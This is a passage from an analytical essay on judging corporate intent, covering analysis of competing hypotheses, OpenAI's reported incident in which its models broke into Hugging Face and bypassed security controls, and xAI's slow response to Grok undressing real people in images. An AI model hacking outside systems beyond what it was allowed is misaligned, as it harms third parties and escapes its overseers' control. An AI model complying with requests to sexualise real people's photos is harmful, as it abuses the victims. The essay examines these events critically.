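Whether a piece of evidence is a smoking gun also depends on the rival explanation. The warning set aside for revenue was 25 times more probable under deliberate delay than under slowness, so it is close to a smoking gun against the defence that nobody could have acted sooner. It was less than twice as probable under deliberate delay as under the trade-off, so against that explanation it was only a straw in the wind. Collier advises against taking the four categories rigidly, and they are probably most useful as a check on language,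 since a critic who calls something a smoking gun should be able to name the innocent explanation it rules out.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate procedure, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. It has eight steps:

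1. List all the reasonable explanations.
2. List the evidence for and against them, including anything one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Put both in a table and judge each item against every explanation in turn.
4. Remove the items that fit every explanation equally well, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Rank the explanations by how much evidence counts against them, not by how much supports them.
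6. Check whether the result depends on one or two items that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the winner.
8. Say what future discovery would change the conclusion.

Experiments on this method are much less encouraging than Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to two groups of intelligence analysts from the same cohort. One group had just been trained in ACH and used it, while the other was untrained in it and could work as they liked. The ACH group were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent, meaning that they were less likely to add up properly.

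Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked at how the fifty analysts did the task. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps, and there was only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. Both papers describe the same experiment, so treating this as a second failure for ACH could count the same evidence twice.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) provides separate evidence from an experiment that used information from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real life. ACH again gave no advantage over using no technique.

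One likely reason is that ACH doesn't account for starting probabilities. Dhami and co-authors point out that its results will differ from those of Bayes' rule when some explanations were much more probable than others to begin with. ACH also has trouble representing how strongly evidence supports each explanation. In the voice-cloning example, the ten-day delay fits all three explanations, so the analyst discards it in step 4. The warning and the advertiser's quick fix both count against slowness, and neither clearly counts against the other two explanations. The analyst would therefore reject slowness and leave deliberate delay and the trade-off tied.

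Perhaps the main benefit of ACH is that it makes an angry critic think of a second explanation at all. These experiments were not designed to detect that, because they gave people the explanations and asked for probabilities. The table is also a good record for other people to check, although it is a poor way to reach the final figure.

Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. A newsroom or a regulator could do the same by having several people estimate the probabilities separately before discussing the case.

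### Was the Hugging Face break-in marketing?

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, some people decided that the whole affair was an advertisement. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Bluesky user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models", since a company that depends on investors had revealed that it had a frighteningly powerful one. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, called this "ridiculous". Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but that connection gives him little reason to defend OpenAI.

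"Marketing" covered at least three accusations. One is that OpenAI staged the break-in, or let it happen, for publicity. Another, which Newton considered slightly stronger, is that the failure was real and OpenAI then presented it as proof of how capable its models were. The third, nearly the opposite, is that OpenAI made the incident look smaller than it was by describing its dealings with a company it had hacked as a partnership. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this complaint, calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

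The staging theory starts with a low probability because companies rarely commit crimes against their business partners to impress customers, and a real accident was plausible. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that the research group Epoch AI already expected leading models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and tests of hacking ability.

The publicity explanation also does badly on a hoop test, because the timeline contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in while it was happening. The order of the announcements in Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) also fits this explanation poorly, since an advertiser would not normally leave its own name out for the first five days.

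Two people also argued that the incident was too damaging to be a publicity stunt. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (Weiß, 2026) quotes the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles, who thought it obvious that admitting to "multiple felonies" was no way to sell a product. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander cited an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused training after the incident. Alexander reasoned that "they wouldn't invent an incident that would make them pause training".

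An expensive action is evidence about motive only if the company would have been less willing to take it if the rival explanation were true. The company must also have been able to foresee the cost, since people often start schemes that turn out badly. Alexander's argument meets both conditions fairly well. A company that had staged an accident to attract investors could expect people to ask how it was responding, and stopping its own product development would defeat the purpose.

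Suppose a sceptic gives the staging theory a 5 percent chance and thinks a pause is ten times less likely if the theory is true than if it is false. After a pause, the odds that the theory is true fall from 1:19 to 1:190, a probability of about half a percent.

Alexander also said what would change his mind. He would "eat crow" if it later came out that OpenAI had needed to rearrange its computer chips anyway and had passed this off as a safety measure. This is step 8 of ACH, and few other commentators on the incident offered anything like it. If OpenAI was going to stop training regardless, the pause was equally probable under both explanations. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the sceptic's probability of staging would return from half a percent to 5 percent. The discovery would cancel Alexander's evidence against staging without providing any evidence for it, though it would be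 good evidence that OpenAI exploited the incident afterwards.

When Alexander wrote in late July, he did not know how much OpenAI had paused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave details. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs continued, but its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

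OpenAI did not give a total cost for the pause. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that experts put the cost of computing for the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million. That is not much for a company of OpenAI's size. The lost time probably cost more. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just insisted it did not need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

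The reason for the pause is not entirely clear. Forlini writes that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's chief executive said that no single event had decided the matter. The company had a second reason to pause, because Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the break-in, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's own safety policy committed it to pausing development of any model that reached the "Critical" level. Yet on 1 September the company again described the two-week pause as a response to the incident.

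The dates help a little, because Altman had already spoken of a pause when OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. But Platformer reported in July that some safety experts thought the break-in itself showed Critical abilities, so the policy may have put pressure on OpenAI from the start.

If the policy did require the pause, Alexander's argument against staging still holds, because OpenAI could have foreseen that a spectacular hack would trigger its own rule. But the pause would be much weaker evidence of how seriously the company took safety, since keeping a public promise under scrutiny is easier to explain than stopping voluntarily. Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI was using safety as a cover for financial trouble. That would be a version of Alexander's condition, but no evidence for it has appeared.

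OpenAI's situation worsened in the autumn. In September it decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The next day it said it had notified "dozens of third parties" about cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a website. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, accused it of stalling throughout, which is a complaint about too little publicity. These events make staging even harder to believe, but they should not count as independent pieces of evidence, because they all followed from the scrutiny that began in July.

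The pause is, however, almost no evidence against the claim that OpenAI exploited a real failure for its own benefit. A company that wanted to look both powerful and responsible might pause and publicize it, and OpenAI did publicly offer the pause as proof that it was "pacing model development". Companies can use restraint to promote their products. In June, when Anthropic released a safer version of its best hacking model, its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

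Better evidence would be the drafts of the July announcement and a comparison with how OpenAI had announced more routine security failures. If it normally published only the facts but described this incident as a sign of unprecedented capability, that would suggest it was exploiting the incident. So would an email asking for more emphasis on how clever the models had been. Until such evidence turns up, it seems very unlikely that OpenAI staged the break-in, and quite likely that it presented the break-in as favorably as it could, as most companies would.

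Hugging Face also gained a good story from the break-in, but nobody concludes from this that it hacked itself. Alexander points out that the company benefits when people think well of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its statement stressed that closed models had refused to help with its investigation and that a Chinese open-weight model had helped instead. Its chief executive shared posts praising that model's "heroic stand", although the model had only analysed the records after the attackers had left.

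## Looking for motive: the Grok images case

Outsiders have better evidence of what managers wanted at xAI than at OpenAI, because former xAI employees talked to reporters, who also obtained internal documents. But nearly all of this evidence dates from 2025, before the slow response began. It explains much more about why Grok would undress people in images on request than about why the company took so long to stop it.

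### From the first pictures to the retests

Since December 2024, X's subscribers had been able to tag Grok under a photo and get an edited version in a public reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In December 2025 xAI opened image generation to every X user. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that about half of the pictures Grok posted between Christmas and New Year's Day showed people in minimal clothing.

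On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and more than 4.4 million, fourteen times as many, from 31 December to 8 January. Musk probably helped the trend spread, but it was well established before he joined in.

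People who found themselves in the pictures complained quickly. One woman posted a photo of herself clothed on 2 January, found Grok's altered version the next day and reported it to X. Two other X users, who later joined the same lawsuit as her, also found and reported pictures in the first days of January.

The company said nothing until 3 January, when X blamed the users. The day before, Ars Technica had checked the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk, and found only an "apology" that a user had asked the chatbot to write. On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, said it had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI, according to Futurism's timeline.

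On 8–9 January X limited the feature to paying users. NBC News found that by the morning of the 9th the public Grok account had largely stopped undressing identifiable people, but the Grok tab inside X and the separate Grok app still did so for free. Several days later X introduced a worldwide block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated pictures of that kind where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

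Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In the first round, it produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporter had told the chatbot that the subject was vulnerable or would feel humiliated, according to the security firm Malwarebytes. Five days later, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts. With so few prompts, the drop from 82 to 67 percent could be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

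Later checks found less abuse, but it had not stopped. In the spring, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised pictures of real women posted to X within a month. In June WIRED found that Grok was still hosting deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced undressing. Reddit users were also complaining about tighter moderation, which is good evidence that the filters were working.

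### Counting the images

Four analyses of the Grok images differ in what they counted. Conger and colleagues estimated the scale for the New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) made a separate estimate, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes in detail. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers the turn of the year. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied the weeks after the restrictions.

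| Who counted | What they counted | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing, 25 December–1 January | Analysis of over 20,000 images, with Google's Gemini judging ages | 53% of images. In 2% of all images, someone appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women, 31 December–8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
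| CCDH | Adults or children in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or suggestive fluids, 29 December–8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 random images | 65% of 4.6 million, or 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| Fontana and colleagues | Requests for an intimate image of a real person that Grok fulfilled, 19 February–27 March | An AI model screened 50,041 conversations, and one person checked every hit | 1,526 conversations, or 3% |

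The CCDH figure of three million is an estimate of pictures, not victims, and may include pictures made with consent. Particle News notes that the group did not examine the users' prompts, the original photos or whether anyone had agreed. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, fits its definition. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023, which gives it a reason to dislike him, but the Times did its own analysis and still found well over a million.

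Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition, so the fall from 65 to 3 percent exaggerates how far the abuse declined. Their most useful finding about the company's conduct is that just nine of the 839 users behind the 1,526 cases accounted for a fifth of the cases. Three researchers could identify those nine from a sample of public posts. X had all the posts, and suspending nine accounts does not require a better filter. This looks like low priority rather than inability, at least for February and March.

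The January counts mainly show that xAI must have known what Grok was doing, because Grok was posting nearly half a million pictures a day, in public, on a site that xAI owned.

### What the inside evidence can support

The main inside account is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, the Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that Knobloch summarised. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that some of xAI's published instructions to Grok have also come up in court. The evidence bears on three separate conclusions: that xAI chose a permissive design, that it knew the risk, and that it planned the delay.

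| Evidence | Chose the design | Knew the risk | Planned the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rules on sexual material | Strong | Moderate | None |
| Published instructions to Grok | Strong | Weak | None |
| The "user active seconds" measure | Weak | None | Very weak |
| Warnings from X's safety staff | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Tiny safety team, senior departures | Weak | Weak | Slightly against |
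| Musk's posts in January | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Growth in downloads and engagement | None | None | Very weak |
| Limit to paying users, regional blocks | Strong | Strong by then | Weak |

These grades are judgements, and some of them are lower than the press coverage would suggest.

### The permissive design was a choice

Former employees are most reliable about what their own jobs involved. Three people told the Post that xAI at first instructed several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, to avoid teaching the chatbot to make it. By summer 2025 that rule had changed. One person who worked with the image generator understood that labelling AI-made nudes was now fine. This person had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

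The change of rule is better evidence of motive than the waiver that opens the Post's story. In spring 2025 xAI asked staff to accept in writing that they would see disturbing material, some of it sexual. The Post has a copy of the waiver, but a company that wanted to block such material would also need people to look at it. The old rule existed to keep Grok from learning to make sexual content, so dropping it is harder to explain innocently. xAI could have been collecting examples of what to refuse, but a 90 percent compliance rate suggests that it wasn't.

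The Post also obtained the instructions for Ani, an animated companion that xAI released that summer. In them, xAI told the chatbot that it was "always a little horny". This proves that xAI wanted sexual content from an invented character, but it isn't evidence of what xAI intended for photographs of real people.

Grok's general instructions are more relevant. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, quotes them in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. xAI published the instructions, so they are authentic, but their meaning in practice is less certain. "Assume good intent" is a sensible instruction for a chatbot that would otherwise refuse to help doctors and novelists. The line about "girl" is harder to defend in a tool that edits photos, if it applied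 to that tool. As with the Ford Pinto memo, it matters which product the document covered and when.

"User active seconds" is weaker evidence of motive than it sounds. The metric measures how long people spend talking to Grok, and Musk championed it in meeting after meeting, according to two people. Raising it is a good reason to build a flirtatious companion but a much weaker reason to tolerate users undressing people in photos, since tagging Grok under a stranger's photo takes a few seconds. Most consumer apps track something similar, including those that refuse such requests.

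xAI did have a written rule on the other side. From January 2025 its policy prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", as the City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), another lawsuit, points out. But a prohibition costs nothing unless somebody enforces it, and a picture of a woman in a bikini might not break this one.

xAI clearly chose to allow more sexual content than its main rivals. Musk hardly disputes this. He said in January that Grok, on its adult setting in the United States, would permit "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". xAI probably also chose to leave open the possibility of people undressing strangers in images, but that conclusion relies heavily on one worker's estimate and on the fact that the company gave the tool to everybody anyway.

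### The risk was known, but by whom?

Two people told the Post that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual pictures of children or celebrities. Former staff may remember the warnings that came true and forget the others. But some of these warnings were in writing, and someone inventing a story would be unwise to mention messages that a court could demand. Users had noticed the problem too. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views.

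The warnings went to managers at X, and it is less clear what reached the people who ran Grok. Safety staff at X struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, although xAI had bought X in March 2025. This detail, which comes from the same account as the warnings, suggests disorganisation. Some of the people who could have changed Grok may never have heard from those who saw the danger.

The safety team's small size, two or three people, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A larger team might still have done nothing about the bikini images. A small group of senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour handled other safety duties. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, the same month xAI opened image generation to everyone.

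Their departures would be strong evidence that xAI knew the risk if they left in protest at the launch. If they left for other jobs, the departures mostly help explain the slow response, because the company faced its worst safety crisis without three of the people who would have handled it. The table therefore lists the departures as slight evidence against a planned delay, though launching anyway could still have been reckless.

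### Did anyone plan the delay?

The Post's sources do not describe any meeting in January at which someone held back a fix. The case for a planned delay therefore rests on what outsiders could see: what Musk wrote, what the company gained and which repairs it made first.

Musk's bikini posts show that he knew about the trend by 31 December and was amused by it. They don't show that he knew about the children, and he was the only person in those pictures who had certainly consented. As criticism grew, he boasted that Grok was reaching the top of app store rankings and announced: "Heavy usage growth of @Grok is causing occasional slowdowns in responses." He added that more computers were coming online as he typed.

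The remark about computers is probably the most revealing of these, because it shows how the same company treated another problem. When heavy use made Grok slow, xAI responded at once and Musk announced it. Adding computers is routine and different engineers would have done it, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that managers had attention available that month and gave it to growth. That favours a knowing trade-off over mere slowness. It does little to distinguish a trade-off from a deliberate delay, since an executive who cared only about growth would write the same posts in either case.

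Musk's defence was narrower than it sounded. He said he was "not aware of any naked underage images", but most of the complaints about children concerned minimal clothing. He also said that if hackers got Grok to do something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately", though users who typed "put her in a bikini" were not hacking.

Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to Sensor Tower figures that the Post cites. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. These figures overlap with Musk's boasts and with the Apptopia figures for early January, so all of these count as a single piece of evidence that xAI had something to gain.

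French prosecutors said in March that the controversy "may have been deliberately generated" to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, CP24 (2026) reported. They alerted the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors can demand documents that journalists can't, so their suspicion deserves more weight than a columnist's, but they described only a possibility. For it to be true, somebody would have had to be thinking about the listing by late December and to have expected investors to like a scandal involving sexual pictures of children. SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI only on 2 February. Emails about the share price from the last week of December would make this theory much more believable.

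A partial fix is evidence of what a company could do and what it was willing to leave alone. The limiting of image editing to paying users shows that xAI could have acted sooner. According to KQED, only subscribers could edit images until December, so the limit largely restored the old arrangement. (Baltimore dates free access to August, so the change may have come in stages.) Either way, X could already tell subscribers from other users on 31 December, and took eight days to use that ability to restrict editing.

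The limit makes most sense as a quick way to get the pictures out of public view, where they were causing the trouble. Critics saw it as a way of selling the abuse, and Grok's reply to users who hadn't paid does read like an advertisement: "You can subscribe to unlock these features". But anyone could still undress strangers in photos without paying by using the Grok app. A company trying either to charge for this or to prevent it would have closed the free route.

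The mid-January blocks are more informative because they come close to the test of handing a company a finished fix. By then xAI had a filter that worked at least partly, and it applied that filter to everyone using X's public Grok account. But in the app, xAI promised to block pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where such pictures were illegal, and the Post found that Americans could still make them.

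So the company accepted a fix for the public pictures, which counts against the idea that it wanted those to continue. But it did so under threat of bans in several countries, and might have refused the same filter on 31 December. In the app, it seems to have rejected a fix it could have applied. The company had decided what to allow there and was not waiting for anything, so this was not a delay in the ordinary sense.

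Other gaps look like carelessness. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised pictures of children that the CCDH had identified were still publicly accessible, according to Particle News. A company gains nothing by leaving illegal pictures of children where regulators can find them. The filters also seem to have covered women better than men. A reporter at The Verge found that Grok readily undressed him in photos he uploaded, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Engineers hurrying to fix the examples in the news could easily have missed this, and it would be a strange thing to plan, so it was probably a mistake.

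Engineers may not have stopped Grok from making sexualised pictures of children in early January, despite signs that they had. Around 2 January Grok began producing replies that it did not make pictures of children in bikinis, and a look through its recent pictures turned up none, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. If engineers had fixed this within days while leaving women unprotected, that would show they could move fast when they wanted to. But at the rate the CCDH measured, someone looking through 100 of Grok's pictures would have had about a 60 percent chance of seeing no sexualised child even if nothing had changed.

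### xAI's account

xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press in November that it had "acted promptly" to tighten protections when bad actors found ways to misuse the tool. It also said that it takes action against accounts and notifies the police. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

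The events of January can be explained innocently, and more convincingly than in the company's own statement. xAI gave a popular tool to everyone just after three senior safety people had announced they were leaving. The number of pictures Grok produced then rose fourteenfold over the New Year holiday, and staff at X did not know whom to call at xAI. Within eight days the company had found a crude way to cut the number of pictures, and about a week later it had a filter. Two weeks is not very long to build a filter that recognises real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that fewer than a tenth of Grok's pictures on X showed people in minimal clothing by 13–14 January, compared with about half at the turn of the year. xAI also met worried state officials, and Pennsylvania's attorney general said he was "encouraged" by its willingness to meet (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General).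 The company also began recruiting for its safety team.

This explains the filter fairly well. It explains the eight days before the limit less well, because restricting the tool required no new technology. The holiday might account for some of that time, but Bier and Musk were both at work and posting about usage. It also doesn't account for 2025, when staff had already seen the requests and users had complained in public, or explain why the app still complied when Reuters tested it.

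It therefore seems most likely that the people in charge knew Grok was undressing women but cared more about growth and keeping it permissive, and that this trade-off, along with a good deal of disorganisation, explains most of the delay. Somebody may instead have delayed deliberately to keep the pictures coming because they brought in users, but no evidence fits that explanation much better than it fits the trade-off.

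### What the lawsuits have added

The lawsuits have added less inside evidence than one might expect from so many. The first class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), dates from 23 January, and Baltimore sued in March. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that an abuse survivor filed another proposed class action in August, alleging that xAI knowingly allows such pictures and trains Grok on them. The training claim would be far worse than anything the Post reported if documents confirmed it, but so far it is an allegation. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Jones's statement in Virginia's complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" is about the design rather than the delay.

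Rankin points out that both states' complaints rely heavily on news reports. Baltimore's complaint cites the Times and WIRED for much of its account, so these complaints seldom count as a source independent of the news reports.

Complaints also need checking against what they cite. Baltimore's lawyers wrote that Grok sexualised more than three million images in the eleven days after Musk's post, but the eleven days the CCDH studied began two days before the post. The lawyers also quote safety promises about Grok's "spicy" mode as the companies' own marketing, but the promises come from a website that is not at one of xAI's usual addresses, so someone other than xAI may have written them.

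The filings add dates from the victims. If X received a report on 3 January, the company could have known about the problem by then, whether or not its managers had read the report. The records that each side must hand over before a trial may show what the company did with the reports. xAI asked for the first class action to be paused during related criminal proceedings and moved to Texas. The judge refused both requests in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Some exhibits in the case are sealed, possibly to protect the plaintiffs rather than the company.

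The most valuable records would be the messages sent between 31 December and 8 January about limiting the tool to subscribers. If nobody suggested this until 7 January, the delay was mostly due to inattention. The case for a deliberate delay would be strong if somebody suggested it on New Year's Day and a manager replied that downloads were doing too well to restrict the tool.

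## Common mistakes in reading intent

Until xAI's messages from the first days of January become public, people can only infer what its managers wanted. Psychologists have tested how well people infer intentions, and many of the errors they found make a slow response look more deliberate than it was. Other errors, and some popular rules of thumb, lead people to excuse the company too easily.

### Why harm looks intended

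In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a very short story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The second version changed "harm" to "help". The chairman wanted exactly the same thing, but only 23 percent of its readers said he had helped the environment intentionally.

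Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his soldiers live (77 and 30 percent). FORRT's replication database entry, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two successful repeats of the study, one with a somewhat stronger effect. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a wider gap, 90.5 against 7.5 percent. The gap was wider still among managers, who might have been expected to sympathise with the chairman.

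The Knobe effect may not be universal. A Persian-language paper, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), reports that none of the sixteen scenarios tested on 416 Iranian students produced it.

The chairman knowingly made a trade-off, so when most people call a company's slow response deliberate, they may mean only that the company did the same. A poll on whether xAI "deliberately" let the pictures continue would be very weak evidence about whether anyone there wanted the delay.

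The same tendency can distort how people see a decision with two effects. When X limited image editing to subscribers on 9 January, fewer people could use it to undress strangers in public replies, and users had a reason to pay. Knobe's results suggest that many people would see the payments as intended and the reduction in abuse as incidental, even if X's managers had cared equally about both.

People's judgments of intent depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) let people choose between several descriptions of what the chairman had done. People rarely called the harm intentional when they could say instead that he had caused it knowingly. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) reports four experiments suggesting that people interpret questions about intentional harming and intentional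 helping differently. Offering people the five explanations for a delay, instead of asking whether it was deliberate, should therefore remove much of the problem.

Guglielmo and Malle also varied the chairman's attitude. When he said that harming the environment would be unfortunate, 40 percent of people called the harm intentional, compared with 82 percent when he said he didn't care, according to *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015). A company that sounds sorry therefore has an advantage over one that jeers. But the chairman expressed regret while making the decision, which is some evidence of what he wanted. Regret in a press release weeks later is much weaker evidence. By the same reasoning, Musk's bikini jokes deserve some weight, because he posted them while the trend was growing.

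### Confusing an act with its consequences

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people assume every action is intentional until something persuades them otherwise. In one of her studies, people read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether each described an accident. Those who had to answer quickly chose the intentional reading more often.

The evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to judge actions intentional is mixed. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports no such effect, and its participants responded faster to unintentional actions than to intentional ones. The general tendency to see actions as intentional is easier to reproduce. In later experiments, people repeatedly watched a video of a mechanism pulling someone's finger down, and judged the movement intentional about 60 percent of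 the time.

The verbs in news reports about delays encourage readers to assume that the delay was deliberate. A reporter could describe the same nine-day delay by writing that a company "sat on" a warning, "held back" a fix, or "had not yet dealt with" the warning, but only the first two phrases suggest intent.

Monroe and his colleagues found that people treat concrete acts differently from their wider results. They told 56 students about a businessman who gives $10 million to a school for poor children. In one version, he does so because terrorists have threatened to kill him. The students rated how intentional his actions were on a scale from 1 to 7.

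| | No threat | Death threat |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete acts, such as writing the cheque | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Wider results, such as helping the children | 5.7 | 2.4 |

The students were right to rate these separately, but people discussing a company often merge them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff intentionally let the hacking test continue. That doesn't mean they intentionally let agents attack Hugging Face two weeks later, and on the evidence so far, they didn't.

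### Judging with the ending in view

Anyone reading about the 27 June alert today knows what happened next, which produces hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They asked others whether a city was negligent if it had decided against the precaution and then flooded. Three-quarters of the first group considered a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the second group found the city negligent. A procedure meant to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

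Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it could not have known the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated a surgeon's decision to operate more harshly if the patient died, although the surgeon had the same information in either case. Anthropic probably benefited from this bias when the false murder tip turned out to have gone to spam.

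To judge the 27 June decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had seen that spring and how many had been false alarms. Letting the test run looks like an understandable mistake if this was the only real problem among 200 alerts, but careless if there had been only three alerts.

A developer's claim that a danger was clear only in hindsight is weak when somebody warned of it at the time, as X's safety staff did over Grok and some OpenAI employees did over the Tumbler Ridge shooter. These warnings show that people could see the danger without knowing the outcome, though they don't prove that the managers were wrong to reject them.

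### Confusing knowledge with carelessness

Even people who assess the risk correctly may assign the wrong state of mind. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and his co-authors tested whether ordinary people can distinguish the Model Penal Code's four states of mind. They recognised purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct well, but could not reliably tell knowing conduct from reckless conduct.

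The difference between recklessness and knowledge matters in the Grok case. When xAI opened image generation to everybody in December, its managers may have been reckless, taking a risk that they hoped would not materialise. By the first week of January, anyone who left the feature on knew that more pictures would follow. A critic who confuses the two will tend to treat evidence about the launch as evidence about the delay.

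Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used two versions of a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could do this, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. People considered the two developers about equally responsible and equally to blame, even though only the first knew what its system could do.

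The comparison isn't clean, because the user ordered the hacking in the first story but only asked for money in the second. The worse user in the first story may have drawn some of the blame away from the worse developer. Equal blame may also be reasonable, since skipping a test can be as bad as ignoring its result. But it would be a mistake to infer equal knowledge from equal blame. Proving that a company never tested its product doesn't show that it knew what the test would have found.

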